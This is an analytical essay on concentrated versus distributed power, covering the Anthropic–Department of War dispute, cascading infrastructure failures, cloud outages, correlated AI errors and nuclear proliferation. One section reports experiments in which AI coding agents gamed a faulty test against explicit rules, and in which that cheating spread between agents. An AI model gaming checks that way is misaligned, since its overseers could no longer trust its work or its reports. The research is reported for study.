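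A single holder of decisive power may still face effective checks within its own institutions. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) want to extend the separation of powers to AI. They treat some advanced AI systems as a fourth centre of power beside people, the state and enterprises, and propose several overlapping authorities to keep the four in balance. They acknowledge that their proposal relies on the institutions of a liberal democracy. Someone who captured those institutions could dismantle the checks, but a foreign country could still act as a check from outside.

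A dispute over Claude, Anthropic's AI model, shows how hard it can be to decide who should check whom. The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for autonomous lethal warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Early in 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

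Anthropic rejected the new terms, and on 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes this account from the appeals court's opinion.

Besides ending its own contract with Anthropic, the government told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, whose *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these measures, called the government's record of its reasons "slim". In August the court set aside a designation that Hegseth had made under a separate law.

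On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government in the other case. Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that the majority found that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk and that the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

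Each side fears control by the other. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the department cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. A company's executives are unelected, and if they could change how an army's AI behaved, they would have the kind of influence that makes hidden loyalties dangerous. But the government could use AI for surveillance that once needed thousands of officials, some of whom might have refused to take part. A supplier's refusal can partly replace refusals by officials, but not if the government can punish the supplier for refusing.

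The dispute shows that having more suppliers can weaken the check that a supplier's refusal places on a government. If each supplier has an independent 30% chance of agreeing to a harmful use, a government with one possible supplier has a 30% chance of getting what it wants, and a government with five has an 83% chance. Having only one supplier would make a refusal more effective, but it would also give that company far more power over the government. The dispute concerns one supplier in a country with working courts, so it is not evidence that a dictatorship is near.

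Congress could avoid this problem by prohibiting particular uses, whichever company supplied the model. Elected representatives would have chosen the prohibition, and it would bind the department as well as its suppliers. But it would protect people only if courts were willing to enforce it against the department. At the hearing in May, two of the three appeals judges questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

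## Shared infrastructure and failures that spread

A supplier can do great harm to its customers without seeking power over them. If airlines, hospitals and banks all run the same program, one mistake by its maker can stop them all at once, even if they have separate owners. Failures like this have so far been expensive but rarely deadly. To become a global catastrophe, such a failure would have to last much longer or reach the systems that supply food, water and electricity.

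### Ten sites with one flaw

The first section's figure of 10⁻²⁰ for the loss of all ten sites, each with a 1% annual risk, holds only if the sites fail independently. Engineers who assess nuclear power stations distrust figures like this. They often assume that some fraction of failures, called β, have a cause that disables every copy at once, such as a flood, a design error or a technician who repeats a mistake on every pump.

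If β is a tenth, each site's 1% chance of failure consists of a 0.9% chance of failing independently and a 0.1% chance of failing with all the others. Independent failures will almost never coincide at all ten sites, so the chance that all ten fail together is about 0.1%. A single site ten times as reliable as each of them would have about the same chance of failing as all ten together.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two sites fail | All of ten sites fail |
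|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

If a tenth of failures have a common cause, going from two sites to ten hardly reduces the risk of losing them all. Making the sites different enough that only a hundredth of failures have a common cause would reduce that risk by a factor of ten. If one failure is enough for a disaster, the single reliable site is much safer than the ten, with a risk of 0.1% against about 8.7%.

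This model is crude because a shared flaw rarely disables every copy. Some owners will not have installed the latest update, and others will have switched off the faulty feature. But nobody can measure β for worldwide failures that have never happened, and even a small β matters far more than the number of sites.

Separate ownership gives little protection if the software is the same. Ten rival banks have separate boards and security teams, but if they all use the same operating system, they share any error in it. Their independence helps only if it leads them to make different choices, such as installing updates on different days.

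Using different software makes shared failures less likely, but it helps less than it would if each program failed independently. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million test cases, several versions failed on the same case much more often than they would have if their errors were independent, because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Mixing different systems can also cause faults. L3Harris Technologies attributed a network shutdown that stopped flights in the United States to an incompatibility between two types of router, according to a headline in Haranas (2026), *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*.

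### How one failure causes others

A common cause affects every copy directly. In a cascade, one part fails first and causes others to fail, so the damage depends on how the parts connect.

In some networks every node has about the same number of links, while in others most nodes have one or two and a few hubs have a great many. Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, simulated both kinds with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links each, then removed nodes and measured how much longer the average route between the remaining ones became. In the network with hubs, removing a random 5% of nodes did not lengthen the average route, because nearly all of them had few links. Removing the 5% with the most links doubled it, and removing about 18% in the same way broke the network into small pieces. In the more even network, routes were about the same length whether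 they removed nodes at random or started with those that had the most links.

Albert and colleagues also tested a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Removing 2.5% of the nodes at random did not change the average route length, and the actual failure rate of routers was only about 0.33%. Removing the same number of hubs more than tripled the average route length, and removing hubs equal to about 3% of all nodes broke up the network.

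This test assumes that a node works as long as some path reaches it, and it ignores repairs and limits on how much traffic each link can carry. John Doyle and colleagues later objected that the routers with the most links are mostly near the edge of the physical Internet, where losing one cuts off only local users. The result is more persuasive for systems that do rely on hubs. For example, a service with a few large, well-run centres may survive decades of accidents but still be easy for an enemy to destroy.

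Important networks also depend on each other. Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two random networks in which each node depends on one randomly chosen partner in the other network. A node fails if its partner fails or if it is cut off from the main surviving cluster in its own network. One failed power station can therefore shut down a computer, which cuts off other computers and shuts down the power stations that depend on them.

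A single random network whose nodes have four links on average keeps a large working cluster until about 75% of its nodes fail. If two such networks depend on each other, the random loss of about 39% of the nodes in one is enough to destroy both. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from about 31% to practically zero. The review *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) also contrasts the gradual decline of isolated networks with the abrupt collapse of interdependent ones. Hubs no longer protect interdependent networks from random faults, because a hub may depend on a partner with very few links.

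In the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, every node depends completely on its partner and has no backup. Real data centres have diesel generators, and operators can run some power stations by hand. Members of the same group later found that the decline becomes gradual again if few enough nodes depend on the other network. A backup can therefore protect much more than the site where it is installed, at least while its fuel lasts.

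Links can also limit damage by spreading a loss among many banks. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) models banks that owe money to one another and to outside creditors, such as depositors, who must be paid first. Suppose there are ten banks, each able to lose one unit without failing, and one of them loses eight. It covers one unit itself and cannot repay the other seven. If it owes the same amount to each of the nine other banks, each loses about 0.8 units and survives. If the banks form a ring in which each owes everything to the next, the second bank loses seven units and fails, the third loses six and fails, and so on until seven banks have failed.

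If the first bank loses 12 units instead, each of the other nine loses about 1.2, which is more than it can cover, and all ten fail. Two unconnected groups of five would do better, because only the first bank's group would fail. Spreading a loss widely is the safest arrangement when the loss is smaller than the total spare money in the system, which is ten units here, but it is as dangerous as the ring when the loss is larger.

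These results assume that the banks are equally indebted, that their debts are large enough to pass losses on, and that nobody rescues them. A central bank that lent money in time would raise the turning point, which is an argument for some central authority even in a divided system. Dividing the banks into groups also has a drawback, because more of the loss falls on the depositors of the banks that fail.

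Computers that share work can fail in much the same way. If ten servers each run at 70% of their capacity and three of them fail, the remaining seven can carry the load by running at full capacity. If a fourth fails, the other six would have to run at 117% of capacity, so they would fail too.

### The outages of 2024 to 2026

Cloud computing, in which companies rent computers and software over the Internet, has a few very large suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70% of the European market, according to *Technical faults expose the fragility of the world's reliance on cloud companies*, in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026). But the most expensive recent failure began with a smaller company.

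On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to a program that runs deep inside Windows to detect attacks. The update made the program look for a 21st value where there were only 20, and the computers crashed, often repeatedly as they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. This was less than 1% of those running Windows, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but people had to repair many of the computers by hand. The insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, not counting Microsoft.

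Three large cloud outages followed in late 2025. On 20 October, two automated processes at Amazon Web Services (AWS) interfered with each other and left an address record empty, so other computers could not connect to a database service in Virginia. Many other AWS services relied on that database, and the disruption lasted about 15 hours. On 29 October, a faulty configuration change disrupted Microsoft's cloud for more than eight hours. On 18 November, an automatically generated file at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, exceeded a size limit and crashed the programs that read it. Many people could not reach X or ChatGPT for about three hours.

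The Microsoft outage of November 2026 lasted longer than any of these three. It began with a July update to the servers that connect users to Microsoft 365, the company's email and office software. As Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, the update contained a fault that could exhaust a server's processor and memory under heavy load. The fault was worse on newer machines, but Microsoft had mostly load-tested weaker ones. The fault caused no problems for more than three months.

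On 12 November, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), some servers were out of service for maintenance and traffic from the video-calling program Teams had moved to the servers that handle email, all during the busiest time of day in North America. Microsoft considers that combination normal and says it would have done no harm without the hidden fault. Constantin puts the missing capacity at nearly 14%, which would by itself have raised the load on the remaining servers by about 16%.

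To protect users from a single broken server, the system moved traffic from any server that stopped responding to a working one. Every server had the same fault, so this spread the failure, and within two hours more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. Waiting traffic also overwhelmed servers as soon as they came back. The fault was months old, so engineers could not fix it by undoing the latest change and had to write a new update.

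Chan (2026) reports in *Microsoft struggles to restore email and other services in a global outage* that British police could not receive crime reports online and that pharmacists warned of delays to prescriptions. Okunytė (2026) reports in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* that 15 guests at a German theme park hotel were injured after the outage blocked warnings about chlorine. Haranas lists OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations affected.

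The risk analysts CyberCube have estimated the insured losses from the three largest incidents.

| Incident | Cause | Reach | Duration | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty security update | 8.5 million computers | 78 minutes to withdraw, days to repair | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| AWS, October 2025 | Empty address record | Users of services that relied on one region | About 15 hours | $38 million to $581 million |
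| Microsoft, November 2026 | Hidden fault under heavy load | Users in 74 countries | 18 hours severe, 38 in total | Probably under $100 million |

Howard (2026), in *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*, gives the last of these figures along with higher ones from other firms, including $700 million from the insurance broker Acrisure. CyberCube's estimate is low partly because many policies do not cover an accidental failure at a supplier. CyberCube also expects actual losses to be limited because most customers had other ways to work. They could still telephone each other and use their computers, which many of CrowdStrike's customers could not.

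Haranas attributes most of the major cloud outages in 2026 to software faults, hardware limits and cooling problems, and only a few to attacks. In February a clean-up program at Cloudflare read an empty value as an instruction to remove everything, and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' Internet addresses. In October an underground cable fault cut power to one of Google's three data centre zones in London. A misconfigured controller then delayed the return of power, and services at banks, courts and hospitals were disrupted for about six hours.

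### Chips and volcanoes

Engineers can usually repair software within days, but physical damage lasts longer. In March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones struck several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Cloud companies separate the data centres in a region so that a fire or power cut at one will not stop the rest, but this gives much less protection against an enemy who can reach them all. Customers had to move their work to AWS data centres elsewhere, and the outage did not become global.

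Advanced chip production would be much harder to move. The Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group calculated that in 2022 Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips and South Korea had the other 31%. The Taiwanese company TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona, and the two groups expected the American share to reach 28% by 2032. Spreading factories across more countries reduces the reliance on Taiwan and South Korea, but factories everywhere still depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns.

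If a war or earthquake stopped chip production in Taiwan, computers already in use would keep working. The harm would build up over months and years as machines wore out and companies could not replace them. This would leave time to ration chips and build factories, though a new factory takes several years. The financial loss could be enormous but still slow enough for people to adapt.

Volcanoes threaten some of the same places. In 2021 Lara Mani, Asaf Tzachor and Paul Cole identified seven "pinch points" where moderate eruptions could damage infrastructure that much of the world relies on. One is northern Taiwan, where the Tatun volcanoes stand close to Taipei and its port. Others include the Luzon Strait, which carries important undersea cables, and the Strait of Malacca, one of the busiest shipping routes. Earlier research on volcanoes and global catastrophe had focused on very large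 eruptions.

Mani and colleagues compare two eruptions to show how much location matters. In 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull closed much of Europe's airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion. The 1991 eruption of Pinatubo in the Philippines was about 100 times more powerful but did less than a fifth as much economic damage. However, Pinatubo killed hundreds of people and Eyjafjallajökull killed none, so the comparison is a guide to economic damage rather than deaths. A moderate eruption at a pinch point would also affect the climate far less than a very large one, which could cause harvests to fail worldwide.

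### Language models that fail alike

Different AI models often make the same mistakes, so buying from several companies can give less protection against a common flaw than it seems to. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

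Models from the same company tended to share more errors. But accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, a mixture of them may therefore offer less variety than expected from the number of suppliers.

Some of this agreement may not be error, because the questions come from a widely used test whose answer key contains known mistakes. Where the key is wrong, two models that both answer correctly count as making the same error, and this would happen most often with the most accurate models. Two models may also choose the same wrong answer because it is the most plausible one, as two students might.

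Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate job applicants, a test that does not depend on that answer key. They simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were probably weak candidates whom any good method would reject, so not all of the difference is due to mistakes. Still, an applicant whom one model misjudged could not count on a better result from another.

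Correlated errors also make it less effective to use one AI system to check another. A model that makes the same mistake as the one it is checking will mark the wrong answer as right, and Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models for this reason. In the previous section's example, three independent suppliers, each with a 1% chance of a hidden loyalty, had a one-in-a-million chance of all being disloyal. If a tenth of each supplier's risk came from a shared source, such as common training data, that chance would be 0.1%, a thousand times higher.

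Misbehaviour can also pass from one AI system to another while they work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that only a program written to cheat could pass. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could report the fault instead. In one experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

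Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest work of six neighbours. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Where the honest agents kept silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. It reached only 12% where honest agents posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

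Cheating spread even when it was caught. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. The agents could still find a method that passed the faulty test in the record of rejected work. A company that lets its agents read a log of failed attempts may therefore be teaching them to cheat.

The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents obeyed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with a single faulty test. The experiments show that a bad example can spread quickly among agents, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

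All the agents in the large networks used the same model, but models behaved very differently in the smaller experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A mixture of models might therefore slow the spread. In an invented example, six agents see each cheat and a quarter of them copy it, so each cheat leads to 1.5 more on average and cheating spreads. If half the agents used a model that never copies, each cheat would lead to 0.75 more and cheating would die out. However, it may be hard to know which model to add. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

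### What large providers do better

Concentration also has advantages for security. In early 2021 attackers used flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software to break into the servers of tens of thousands of organisations. The victims ran the software on their own machines and had to install the fixes themselves, which many were slow to do. Microsoft's online version did not have the flaws. A small company can rarely afford a team that watches for attacks day and night, while a large provider can spread the cost across millions of customers.

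A provider can also repair its service for everyone at once. In November 2026 Microsoft's engineers fixed the company's own servers, and customers had nothing to install. After the CrowdStrike failure, thousands of organisations each had to find and repair their own machines. But Microsoft's customers could not speed up the repair, even if they had urgent work and skilled staff.

Suppose 1,000 companies run their own email and each loses it for 20 hours a year at random times. On average, two or three are without email at any moment. If they all move to a provider that fails for only two hours a year, each company loses a tenth as much time, but all 1,000 lose email together. This is a good exchange for most companies, but it may not be for hospitals, because a hospital whose systems fail can normally send patients to another whose systems still work.

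A large provider is also a more valuable target. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key, which vouches for a user's identity, to read email at 22 organisations, including that of the US Commerce Secretary. Breaking into 22 separate email systems would probably have taken much more work. Albert and colleagues found this weakness in networks with hubs. Good security makes a successful attack less likely, but it doesn't reduce the damage if one succeeds.

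We think the case for large providers is strong for everyday faults and ordinary crime, which cause most losses. It is much weaker for rare events that disable a provider for weeks. Customers have little reason to consider such events when choosing a supplier, because each company bears only its own losses and not the extra difficulty that others face when everyone fails at once. Regulators could correct this without breaking up the providers by requiring essential services to keep a tested alternative.

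### From an outage to a catastrophe

None of these outages came close to a global catastrophe. Bostrom and Ćirković set the threshold for one at $10 trillion, about a month of world economic output. The estimate for CrowdStrike is $5.4 billion, nearly 2,000 times smaller, though it covers only some of the victims.

An outage would first have to last much longer. People can manage without email for two days by using telephones and paper. After a month, companies that could not issue invoices or pay staff would begin to fail. A software fault is unlikely to last that long if the machines are intact and the engineers can still communicate. Physical damage is more dangerous because spare parts may not exist. Large power transformers, for example, often take more than a year to make and deliver.

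The failure would also have to spread to food, water or power supplies. Modern cities depend on frequent deliveries of food, and the pumps that supply water and fuel need electricity. Power grids and communication networks depend on each other, as in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues. Engineers need to communicate to restart a grid, and most communication networks have backup power for only hours or days.

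In April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Engineers restored most of it by the next morning, partly with electricity from France and Morocco. If every country's grid had failed for the same reason, no neighbour could have helped. Shared infrastructure is therefore most dangerous when the systems needed for recovery have the same flaw as the systems that failed.

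A war could create several of these conditions at once. An enemy can deliberately attack the hubs, their backups and repair crews. An accident during a crisis might also look like an attack. Cloudflare's engineers at first suspected an attack when an oversized file of their own caused an outage in November 2025.

Some invented numbers illustrate how much war could add to the risk. Suppose that in a peaceful year, a month-long worldwide failure has a 0.1% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 10% chance of cutting off food or power on a large scale. The annual risk of such a cutoff is then 0.01%. Now suppose that one year in a hundred brings a major war, in which a month-long failure has a 20% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 50% chance of cutting off food or power. War then adds 0.1 percentage points to the average annual risk, about nine-tenths of the total. If the real numbers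 are anything like these, recent accidents are a poor guide to the largest danger, though they do show where the weak points are.

Even a catastrophe on this scale would probably not cause human extinction, because many people grow their own food and live with little electricity. A permanent collapse of civilisation is the more plausible existential risk, but if books and skilled people survived, they would probably allow rebuilding unless something else prevented it, such as a ruined climate or continuing war.

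AI could also make long failures more likely, because a shared error of judgement may look like normal service, whereas an outage is obvious within minutes. If most banks, hospitals and governments relied on models with the same flaw, they might act on bad advice for years, and checking it with a second model might not reveal the error. The fault in Microsoft's servers was in a program that engineers could test, yet it went unnoticed for more than three months, until the servers stopped. A model that gives bad advice may never stop running, so there may be no such event to reveal its flaw.

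## What the record of nuclear weapons shows about the number of holders

Nobody has lived under a world government or through a race to superintelligence, so arguments about them depend heavily on models and invented numbers. Nuclear weapons provide about eighty years of evidence. One state had them in 1945 and nine have them now, and each of the nine has had to decide who may order their use. The evidence is still limited, because no war has involved both sides using nuclear weapons.

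### The American monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The only nuclear attacks in history, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, took place at the start of this period, when no enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The nuclear monopoly did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in 1948, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year. For most of the period the United States had a few dozen bombs at most, so these years are weak evidence of what a state with an overwhelming lead would do.

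The monopoly also encouraged other countries to build their own bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that the use of the bomb led the Soviet Union to speed up its project and Britain to restart one it had paused. Spies helped the Soviet scientists, but Bostrom notes that the scientists would have succeeded within another year or two without them.

### A single owner for the dangerous plants

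American officials expected to lose their nuclear monopoly and considered giving it up first. In March 1946 a board of five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed in the Acheson–Lilienthal report that an international body should own every dangerous nuclear facility in the world.

In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) first studied a simpler plan in which states would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. They concluded unanimously that it would fail. Peaceful and military programmes share most of their steps, so inspectors would have to judge what a country intended to do with a lawful plant. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors. Few good scientists would want such dreary work, and inspectors who did no research could not recognise a new method. Each country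 would also suspect the others of cheating, and so have a reason to cheat too.

Their solution was an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and production plants, and do all research on nuclear explosives. Countries could still do other research and run safer reactors under licence. Inspection would become much easier, because any uranium mine that did not belong to the Authority would be illegal whatever its purpose.

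Barnard and colleagues wanted to centralise control of the plants and stockpiles but spread the sites among many countries, since the Authority could not defend them against the host country's army. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could keep up by seizing theirs.

Spreading the plants carried the risk that a country would seize one to make a bomb. Bernard Baruch, who presented a revised version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, said that a country starting from nothing might need several years, but a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. He therefore called for swift and certain punishment that no great power could veto (speech reproduced in Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946).

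### Why the plan failed

The veto was one obstacle. Baruch made one major change to the consultants' plan, which was to insist on punishment without a veto. The consultants had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union, according to a US government history published by OSTI, the Department of Energy's scientific information office. The Soviet Union had few allies at the United Nations and could expect to lose most votes there.

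The two sides also disagreed about whether disarmament or international control should come first. The United States would give up its bombs in stages, and only after each stage of control was working. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb before serious negotiations on control. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign surveyors while the United States still had bombs if the American plan were adopted, whereas the Soviet plan required the United States to disarm before anyone could check that others were not arming.

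Stalin may not have wanted an agreement, whatever its terms. He had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from his archive which show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely and accepted international inspection in principle after the Americans criticised them for ignoring it. But Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. At the end of 1946 the UN commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented its adoption.

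Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. The American government had lost hope in the plan by mid-1946. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn against drawing a general rule from one case, since a single large shock could have changed the outcome. The episode does show that a government with a monopoly can seriously consider surrendering it, and it suggests that a shared owner is hardest to create when one side already has the weapon and another expects to have it soon.

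### Waltz and Sagan

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1981 that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might be better than no spread at all. He reasoned that a state that attacks a nuclear power risks losing its cities, and that no likely gain is worth that risk. He thought even reckless leaders would see this, because it requires little calculation. In his view, a small arsenal is enough to deter an attack as long as some of it would survive a first strike.

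Scott Sagan replied that organisations as well as leaders control nuclear weapons. Armed forces follow routines, compete for budgets and hide their mistakes, and some officers may favour attacking a rival before it has a usable arsenal. Every new nuclear state adds a complicated organisation that can have an accident. A poor or unstable state may have worse safeguards than the United States, whose own record alarmed him. Waltz answered that new nuclear states would have small arsenals, which are easier to guard, and strong reasons to guard them well.

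One of the incidents behind this worry occurred on 5 November 1956, during the Suez Crisis and the Soviet invasion of Hungary. *A Double-Edged Sword* (Sanaei, 2021) recounts that reports arrived within a short time of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, and a British aircraft shot down there. The jets turned out to be a flock of geese, the fighters were a few planes escorting the Syrian president home from Moscow, and the British aircraft had come down because of a mechanical fault. Officers treated these unrelated errors as parts of one attack because they came during a crisis, though they might have dismissed each report on a quiet day.

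Waltz and Sagan could both be right. Suppose two rivals without nuclear weapons have a 1% chance of war each year. With nuclear weapons, the chance that they deliberately start a war falls to 0.1%, but each arsenal adds a 0.05% chance of an accidental one. The total chance of war falls from 1% to about 0.2%, as Waltz would expect. But if every war between them is now nuclear, expected deaths rise as long as a nuclear war would kill more than five times as many people as a conventional one, and it could easily kill a hundred times as many.

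### What the statistics can test

Political scientists have tried to test these claims by recording disputes between pairs of states (dyads) year by year and comparing pairs in which both states, one state or neither had nuclear weapons. In a well-known 2009 study, Robert Rauchhaus found that two nuclear states were much less likely to fight a full war but more likely to have smaller clashes. This pattern is called the "stability–instability paradox". If both sides believe that neither will risk nuclear war, limited fighting may seem safer.

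Bell and Miller (2015) reanalysed his data in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*. The earlier work implied that pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, and Bell and Miller attributed this figure to a computational error. Impossibly large estimates are a known problem when a group contains few or no wars. If no pair in the group has ever fought, the best-fitting estimate of the effect is infinite, and the figure the software reports may mean very little.

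Using methods they considered more suitable, Bell and Miller found no significant difference in the chance of war. Nuclear pairs also did not have more small clashes once the analysis allowed for their earlier conflicts. In their account of the work, Bell and Miller (2013) point out that nuclear states have other reasons to avoid fighting each other. Conventional war between great powers is very costly, and most nuclear states are far apart. Nuclear weapons may still affect the chance of war, because with so few cases the analysis could miss even a large effect.

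The choice of comparison also matters. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, examined 566,221 yearly observations of pairs of states from 1954 to 2010. On their scale from 0 to 6, the average level of conflict was 0.25 for nuclear pairs and 0.01 for pairs without nuclear weapons. This gap is weak evidence that nuclear weapons make states more aggressive, because the second group includes pairs such as Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about. There were also only 44 nuclear pairs, of which 25 had no conflict and five accounted for most of the total.

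Bailo and Goldsmith therefore built an artificial comparison for each of three rivalries. They made a weighted mixture of other pairs of states with a history of conflict similar to the real pair's before both its members had nuclear weapons, then compared the two after that point. India and Pakistan fought more than their artificial counterpart. China and India did not, and neither did North Korea and the United States, although that pair had few years of data. The paradox therefore held in one of the three cases, and the match before nuclearisation was imperfect because conflicts are rare.

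Other researchers have found larger effects by asking different questions. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) compares nuclear pairs only with one another and finds that a military dispute is 950% more likely when the nuclear balance is stable, which would raise an annual chance of 1% to 10.5%. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) includes indirect conflicts, which most datasets omit, and finds that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to have them. Nuclear weapons may therefore have shifted some fighting from direct to indirect conflict.

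There is somewhat more agreement that nuclear weapons protect their owners. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear weapons as shields*, studied international crises from 1945 to 2000 and found that opponents of nuclear states were more reluctant to use violence, though crises were about as common. Bell and Miller found that a nuclear state has more low-level conflicts with non-nuclear states, apparently because its interests expand. Suh (2022), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, shows that this result depends on treating very different pairs of states alike. With other methods, the more robust finding is that other states are less likely to target a nuclear state.

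Sanaei's work suggests that this protection comes partly from the danger Sagan describes. In his model, a conventional war has some chance ρ of turning nuclear without the leaders' authorisation. If the attacker expects to gain *w* from a conventional war and lose *C* in a nuclear one, attacking is worthwhile only if

(1 − ρ)*w* > ρ*C*

With *w* = 1 and *C* = 999, a risk of 0.1% is enough to deter the attack. But the defender also fears losing control of its weapons, so it should be less willing to fight back if deterrence fails. Sanaei finds both patterns in data on past disputes. He estimates ρ from features of each arsenal because nobody can observe it directly. If he is right, perfectly safe weapons would deter fewer small attacks, and a state that improves its safeguards gives up some protection.

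None of these studies can estimate the chance of nuclear war between nuclear states, because it has never happened. They are evidence about conventional wars and smaller disputes. The accidents that worried Sagan may matter more for the risk of a global catastrophe.

### Nine nuclear states

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

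The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear states and bars its other members from acquiring the weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty relies largely on promises and inspection, a combination that Barnard and colleagues considered hopeless. It has limited the number of holders better than they expected, though Iraq hid much of its weapons programme from inspectors until after the Gulf War of 1991. It has not removed the weapons from states that already had them.

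The number of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 at the Cold War peak to roughly 12,000 now, although more states have them. Fewer warheads should make the worst possible war less destructive, even if they do not make war less likely.

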